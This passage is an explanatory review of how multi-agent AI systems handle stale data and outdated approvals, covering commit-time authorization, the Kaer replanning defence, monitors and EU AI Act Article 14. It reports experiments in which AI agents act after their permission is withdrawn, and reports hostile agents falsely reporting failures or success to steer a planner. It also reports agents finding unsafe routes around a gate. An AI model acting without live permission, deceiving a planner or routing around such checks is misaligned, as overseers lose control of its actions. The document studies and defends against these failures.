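Better models would help resolve conflicts, since systems like CoAgent depend on their judgement once they know about a change. But even a perfect model can't respond to a change it hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues give other reasons not to rely on better models alone. They argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, that negotiating in ordinary language is wasteful, and that nobody can properly audit coordination that happens inside a model.

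Yang and colleagues argue that existing database methods are not enough, because agents are unpredictable and repeating their work takes far more resources than repeating a database operation. Khan's results weaken this argument, at least for tasks that divide into short units.

It is not enough for all copies of the shared data to agree in the end, because they can agree on a bad result. In the canary case, the result was bad even though nobody disagreed about which image the canary had.

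Software teams already have branches, automated tests and other tools for working in parallel. Yang and colleagues accept these as a starting point but say agents still need clear rules about what they can rely on while they think, and what happens when a conflict forces them to go back.

How much priority this problem deserves also depends on how common such failures are, which remains unclear. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that attributed 36.9 percent of failures in multi-agent systems to "misalignment" between agents, and they trace this category to stale readings and inconsistent data. Khan considers misalignment a different kind of failure, and says that surveys largely miss concurrency problems because current tests seldom make agents compete for shared data. The problem does occur in real software, though. Khan reproduced a bug in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from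 ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

### Agents that provoke a new plan on purpose

The methods above assume that agents are honest. In many systems, a central planner assigns work to other agents and revises the plan when one of them reports a problem. A hostile agent could report a false problem to provoke a revision, or word its report to steer the new plan.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) limit this influence in *Kaer*. An agent that fails has to choose the reason from a fixed list that includes missing input and denied access, and the planner never sees the agent's own words. The planner can change only unfinished work, using seven kinds of repair, such as repeating a step or giving it to another agent. The new plan must also satisfy rules about what each agent may do and who may receive its results. A limit on the number of repairs prevents endless revision.

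With two recent models, Kaer blocked 92 and 88 percent of attacks, compared with 70 and 80 percent for an earlier defence called ControlValve and 35 and 48 percent for a system with no defence. It also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, 64 and 66 percent compared with 54 and 34 percent. The test had only 14 tasks and 14 kinds of attack, so these figures are rough.

A hostile agent can't write the new plan, but it can still cause delay by choosing when to report a failure and which reason to give. It can also prevent a revision by falsely claiming success. Most of the attacks that got through used unchecked results. In a comparison, having a language model check each result raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87 to 97 percent. The fixed list of reasons also prevents honest agents from explaining unusual problems to the planner.

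## Approvals given to AI agents before other agents move

An approval can go out of date, just as a reading can. Suppose an overseer approves a purchase at ten o'clock because a supplier's agent has promised delivery by Thursday, and the purchasing agent pays at half past eleven. If the supplier's agent postpones the delivery between those times, the purchasing agent pays under an approval that the overseer would no longer give. CoAgent notifies an agent of such changes and relies on the agent to judge what they affect. That is not enough for an approval, because an agent should not decide for itself whether it still has permission.

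### Three ways an approval can fail

The approver may withdraw the approval before the agent acts. The approval may still stand even though something it was based on has changed. Or it may never have covered what the agent did, as when someone approves an order for 20 crates and the agent buys 200.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security advisories about three AI agent products, whose makers have since fixed the faults. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. A program that only looks for changes since the approval would have missed those 12 cases. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The counts don't show how common each failure is, since 13 of the 17 advisories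 concern one product.

The withdrawal of an approval is easy to miss because everything else can stay the same. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent is about to install new software when the approver revokes the only approval for the installation. The software and its destination are unchanged, so a check of their version numbers passes and the installation goes ahead.

### Checking the approval at the commit point

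Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, checks the approval at the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect that will then become durable. The action may go ahead only if a single justification meets five conditions:

| Condition | What must be true at the commit point |
|---|---|
| Live grant | The approver has not withdrawn the approval, and it names this exact action |
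| Current premises | The facts the approval relied on still hold |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete |
| Exact match | The action about to happen is the approved one, with the same target and content |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the agent or the branch of work it belongs to |

A program called CommitGate carries out the check together with the service that performs the action:

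1. The agent submits the exact action it wants to take.
2. A trusted program collects signed statements from whoever is responsible for each fact. An approval service confirms that the approval stands, for example, and a database confirms the current version of a record. The agent can't write or alter these statements.
3. CommitGate goes through the available justifications one at a time until it finds one that meets all five conditions. If there is none, it refuses the action.
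4. The service checks again in the same indivisible operation that carries out the action.

The last step is necessary because an approver can withdraw an approval after CommitGate has checked it. In one set of tests, programs that checked the approval shortly before acting caught every withdrawal made before the check but none made after it.

When separate services handle the approval and the action, a single operation can't cover both. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation that is valid only for that exact action, works once and soon expires. The service that carries out the action uses up the reservation as it does so. The reservation stays valid even if the approver changes their mind after the approval service issues it. If it lasts one second and each service's clock is accurate to within a thousandth of a second, the agent could still act up to 1.002 seconds after the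 approval service issued it.

### Two approvals that must not be combined

The least obvious part of the method is the requirement for a single justification, which Santos-Grueiro explains with an agent that wants to change ticket 42 in a support system. Someone approves the change (approval 3) when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves the change for the new version (approval 4) but later revokes that approval.

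| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, for version 8 |

A program that checks the two conditions separately will find a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), and let the change through. But nobody approves of changing the ticket as it now stands. The person who gave approval 3 hasn't seen version 8, and the person who gave approval 4 has since said no.

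The faulty program lets different justifications meet different conditions, when it should require a single justification that meets them all. To prevent this, each signed statement carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and CommitGate rejects any set of statements that mixes justifications.

The same rule keeps the method from being too strict. A new approval for version 8 would be enough by itself, despite the outdated approval 3. Santos-Grueiro found the mixing error only in constructed cases, not in the 17 advisories. The error is still plausible where one department or company is responsible for the approval and another for the facts behind it.

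### How agents respond when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro gave five language models 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed while the agent was working. The instructions allowed the agent to modify the system only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs the agent was not told of the change, in some it received a notice, and in others it could query the current status. The table covers runs with no gate in place and gives the number, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent finished the task with an action it no longer had permission for.

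| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.

The first column overstates the models' failures because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change, so any completed task counted as a violation. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the records. Four of the models still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14 runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

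Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Notices can arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 failures after a notice, Qwen2.5-7B had sent the final action together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

In a second experiment, agents fixed real bugs in a software library, tested the result and published it. The approver withdrew permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read the approval. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the live system in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, none of them did. In 11 of the 12 checked runs, they instead published to a test system, which the instructions had named as the alternative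 and for which they had separate permission. In the other run, the agent stopped. The other two models seldom got as far as publishing even when nothing had changed, so little can be concluded from their results.

Ordinary performance tests can miss agents that act after permission is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark gave them full scores because it compares only the final state of the database.

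CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program applying the same policy. The whole process, including the reservation, took about 50 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to decide what to do. A refusal causes a longer delay, because the agent then has to find another approach or wait for a person.

### What the proofs assume

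Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every action the gate lets through has a complete and current justification. The proofs concern an abstract model of the system and rest on these assumptions:

- Every protected action goes through the gate, and the final check and the action happen as one step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to the approval.
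- Those who sign the statements do so honestly, never reuse an identifier, and name the version that was current when the approver decided. Nobody can forge their signatures.
- When an approval passes between services, their clocks agree to within a known limit.

Engineers can test the first and last assumptions, but they can't test whether the list in the second is complete. The proofs also don't cover crashes, policy changes or errors in the actual software. The two prototypes that linked separate services didn't fully meet the third assumption, so the strongest proof doesn't apply to them.

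### Which commitments should lapse when others move?

An approval that lapses after every change would block many safe actions, as the version check in Zheng and colleagues' tests did. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval depended on the version of the whole ticket. Someone then changed a field that the agent had never read, and the gate blocked 16 actions across the five models. An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent two changes to the same ticket at once, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second.

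An approval should lapse when a change could have altered the approver's decision. An agent can apply the same test to its own decision to judge whether a check is worth making. The approver should name the facts that matter and give a range for each. "The price is at most £9,200" is a better premise than "the price is £9,000", because a £10 rise would cancel an approval based on the second for no good reason. Limiting premises in this way also makes it harder for a hostile agent to block others by making trivial changes.

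Permissions and limits need different treatment. A permission to buy should lapse if the supplier changes the delivery date, but a spending cap should stay in force whatever the supplier does. If a limit lapsed whenever another agent moved, that agent could remove it at will. A commitment meant to deter other agents should stay in force for the same reason.

An agent's permission to use its fallback must not depend on the assumptions behind its original approval. Otherwise, if those assumptions fail, the agent loses permission to use the fallback along with the approval, and may be unable even to cancel a booking it has already made.

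### Expiring, conditional and staged approvals

An expiring approval lapses after a set time. A conditional approval is valid only if a program confirms certain facts at the commit point. A staged approval covers the steps the agent can undo, and the overseer decides separately about the step the agent can't undo.

In a made-up example, a company's agents make 100 purchases a day, and a person takes three minutes to review each one. A fifth of the approvals with time limits expire before the agent can use them and need renewal, and 8 percent of the conditional approvals fail their condition and go back to the reviewer.

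| Approval | Delay | Reviewer's time per day | How agents can get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring | None, unless it runs out | 6 hours | An agent may keep renewing an approval and never act |
| Conditional | A fraction of a second if the condition holds | 5.4 hours | Two agents may each wait for the other to go first |
| Staged | A second wait for the reviewer | 10 hours | An agent may hold something others need while it waits |

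The right expiry time depends on how fast the facts change and how long the agent needs. If a supplier changes its delivery promise once every 50 hours on average, the chance that it does so before the approval expires is 2 percent for a one-hour approval and 38 percent for a 24-hour one. An approval can also expire before the agent has time to use it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, almost no reservations that expired after a tenth of a second succeeded with a program that took about a third of a second to use each one, compared with about 96 percent with a faster program.

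Making reservations last longer doesn't help when agents compete for the same thing. When 16 requests for the same item arrived together, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change had made them out of date. The result was the same whether the reservations lasted one second or ten.

Conditional approvals take the least work, but they can cause a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other. A buyer's approval may let its agent pay only once a delivery date is confirmed, while the supplier's agent may confirm a date only after payment. One side then has to go first, for example by paying a refundable deposit.

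An approval can combine conditions, an expiry time and stages. Conditions suit facts that a program can check at the commit point, and an expiry time covers facts that it can't. Stages add a review, which is worth the delay when the last step is irreversible and the overseer will know more by then.

### Where oversight should act

The most familiar proposal is that a person should review every serious action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues that an approval prompt achieves little by itself. Reviewers also need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it has done, and have real control over it. Companies often provide the prompt without the rest, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

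Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the figures for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and someone asked to approve the result alone would have had no reason to refuse. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

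Going through the steps takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. At 240 words a minute, the 7,230-word log takes half an hour to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can meaningfully check. Their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommends a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay. They also say that withdrawing a permission partway must interrupt the agents at once. People can't do this for thousands of actions a day, so most of these checks have to be automatic.

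Automatic gates at the commit point can keep up, but they can enforce only conditions that someone has written down, and they may stop the work without making it safe. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe one in which a gate blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate this finding's certainty as very low because it comes from a single study. The agents in Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks did much better after a refusal, probably in part because their instructions named a permitted alternative.

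A monitor can catch problems that nobody listed. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends automated monitors that halt the agent or alert a person. The report says the need for monitors grows with the stakes, the difficulty of undoing the action, and the agent's freedom to choose its tools. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm the people it alerts.

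A monitor can control an action only if its signal is clear enough to act on, enough time remains, someone or something can stop the agent, and a rule determines what to do. If an alert appears two seconds before a payment and the person on duty needs four minutes to respond, the alert can help with the investigation but can't prevent the payment. The monitor therefore needs the power to pause the agent before any irreversible step without waiting for a person, who can then decide what happens next.

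Finally, overseers can set limits before the agent starts, such as a budget or a list of permitted suppliers. Reid and colleagues add that an agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the task requires. Limits take no time during the action and don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But they allow bad purchases within the budget as well as good ones, so they cap the damage without preventing it.

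These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each handles cases the others miss. Limits should come first, since they still hold when the other safeguards fail. Gates suit premises that a program can look up, and monitors suit changes that nobody foresaw. People can then review the few irreversible actions that need judgement. Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its access, and to give those people the time and training to do it.

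How much of this is possible depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that controls the whole system can require a signed statement for every premise. In a shared system, the organisations have to agree to provide these statements. In an open environment, an overseer may have only another agent's claim, and should treat it as evidence of uncertain reliability.

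### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight. It covers only "high-risk" systems, which are those for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and those that are part of certain regulated products. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not count. According to the consolidated legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

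- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

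The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't mention approvals that become outdated when other agents move. Its last requirement implies a fallback, because switching an agent off halfway through a task may leave things in an unsafe state.

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the Commission, Sirkkavaara and Wehrung (2026) disagree about what oversight of AI agents should emphasize. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for recording decisions, argues that overseers need a recorded decision for every consequential action, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a data theft. Wehrung replies that overseers should first have to justify why the agent had all those permissions together. The legal text supports oversight during use but doesn't settle how detailed the records must be. By the end of the exchange, both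 accept that oversight needs to address both the individual actions and the combined permissions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems placed on the market before the date that applies to them are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

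### An approval record for a purchase

This made-up example shows what an overseer could write down. A company needs 200 battery packs for an installation on Friday. A supplier's agent offers them for £9,000 and promises delivery by Thursday at 17:00. A local dealer has the same packs for £10,400 and will hold them until Wednesday at noon. If the packs arrive late, an idle crew will cost the company £14,000.

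The supplier saves £1,400, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of late delivery is below 1,400 / 14,000, or 10 percent. On Monday, the overseer puts that chance at 4 percent and approves the purchase with this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay this supplier up to £9,200 for 200 packs of the quoted model |
| Premises | The supplier's agent still promises all 200 by Thursday at 17:00; the installation is still on Friday |
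| Must finish first | The engineers' check that the model fits |
| Expiry | Wednesday at 11:00 |
| Triggers for a re-check | Any change to the offer; four working hours without contact from the supplier's agent; the dealer releasing its packs; always just before payment |
| Fallback | Buy from the dealer for £10,400, under a separate approval valid until Wednesday at noon |
| Limit | One order only, from either seller |
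| Who can withdraw it | The overseer or a named deputy, at any time before payment |

The approval expires an hour before the dealer's hold ends, so that the agent still has time to use the fallback. The dealer's stock is a trigger rather than a premise. If that stock is lost, the overseer needs to know, but the approval shouldn't lapse automatically, because the supplier's offer would then be more valuable.

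On Tuesday afternoon, the agent is ready to pay. The gate looks up the supplier's currently promised delivery time, which has moved to Friday at 9:00, so the approval lapses even though nobody has withdrawn it. If the chance of a late delivery is now 30 percent, the expected loss from delay is £4,200, three times the saving.

The supplier's agent then offers to deliver 150 packs on Thursday. The purchasing agent has an approval for 200 packs. Combining that approval with this offer would repeat the mistake with the two ticket approvals, so the purchasing agent must get a new approval or buy from the dealer.

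The gate can confirm what the supplier's agent promises at payment, but not that it will keep the promise. If the supplier's agent postpones the delivery on Wednesday evening, the company will already have paid and the dealer's hold will have ended. The overseer's 4 percent has to include that risk. Paying on Wednesday morning instead of Tuesday would leave less time for the promise to change after payment, as long as the agent still pays before 11:00.
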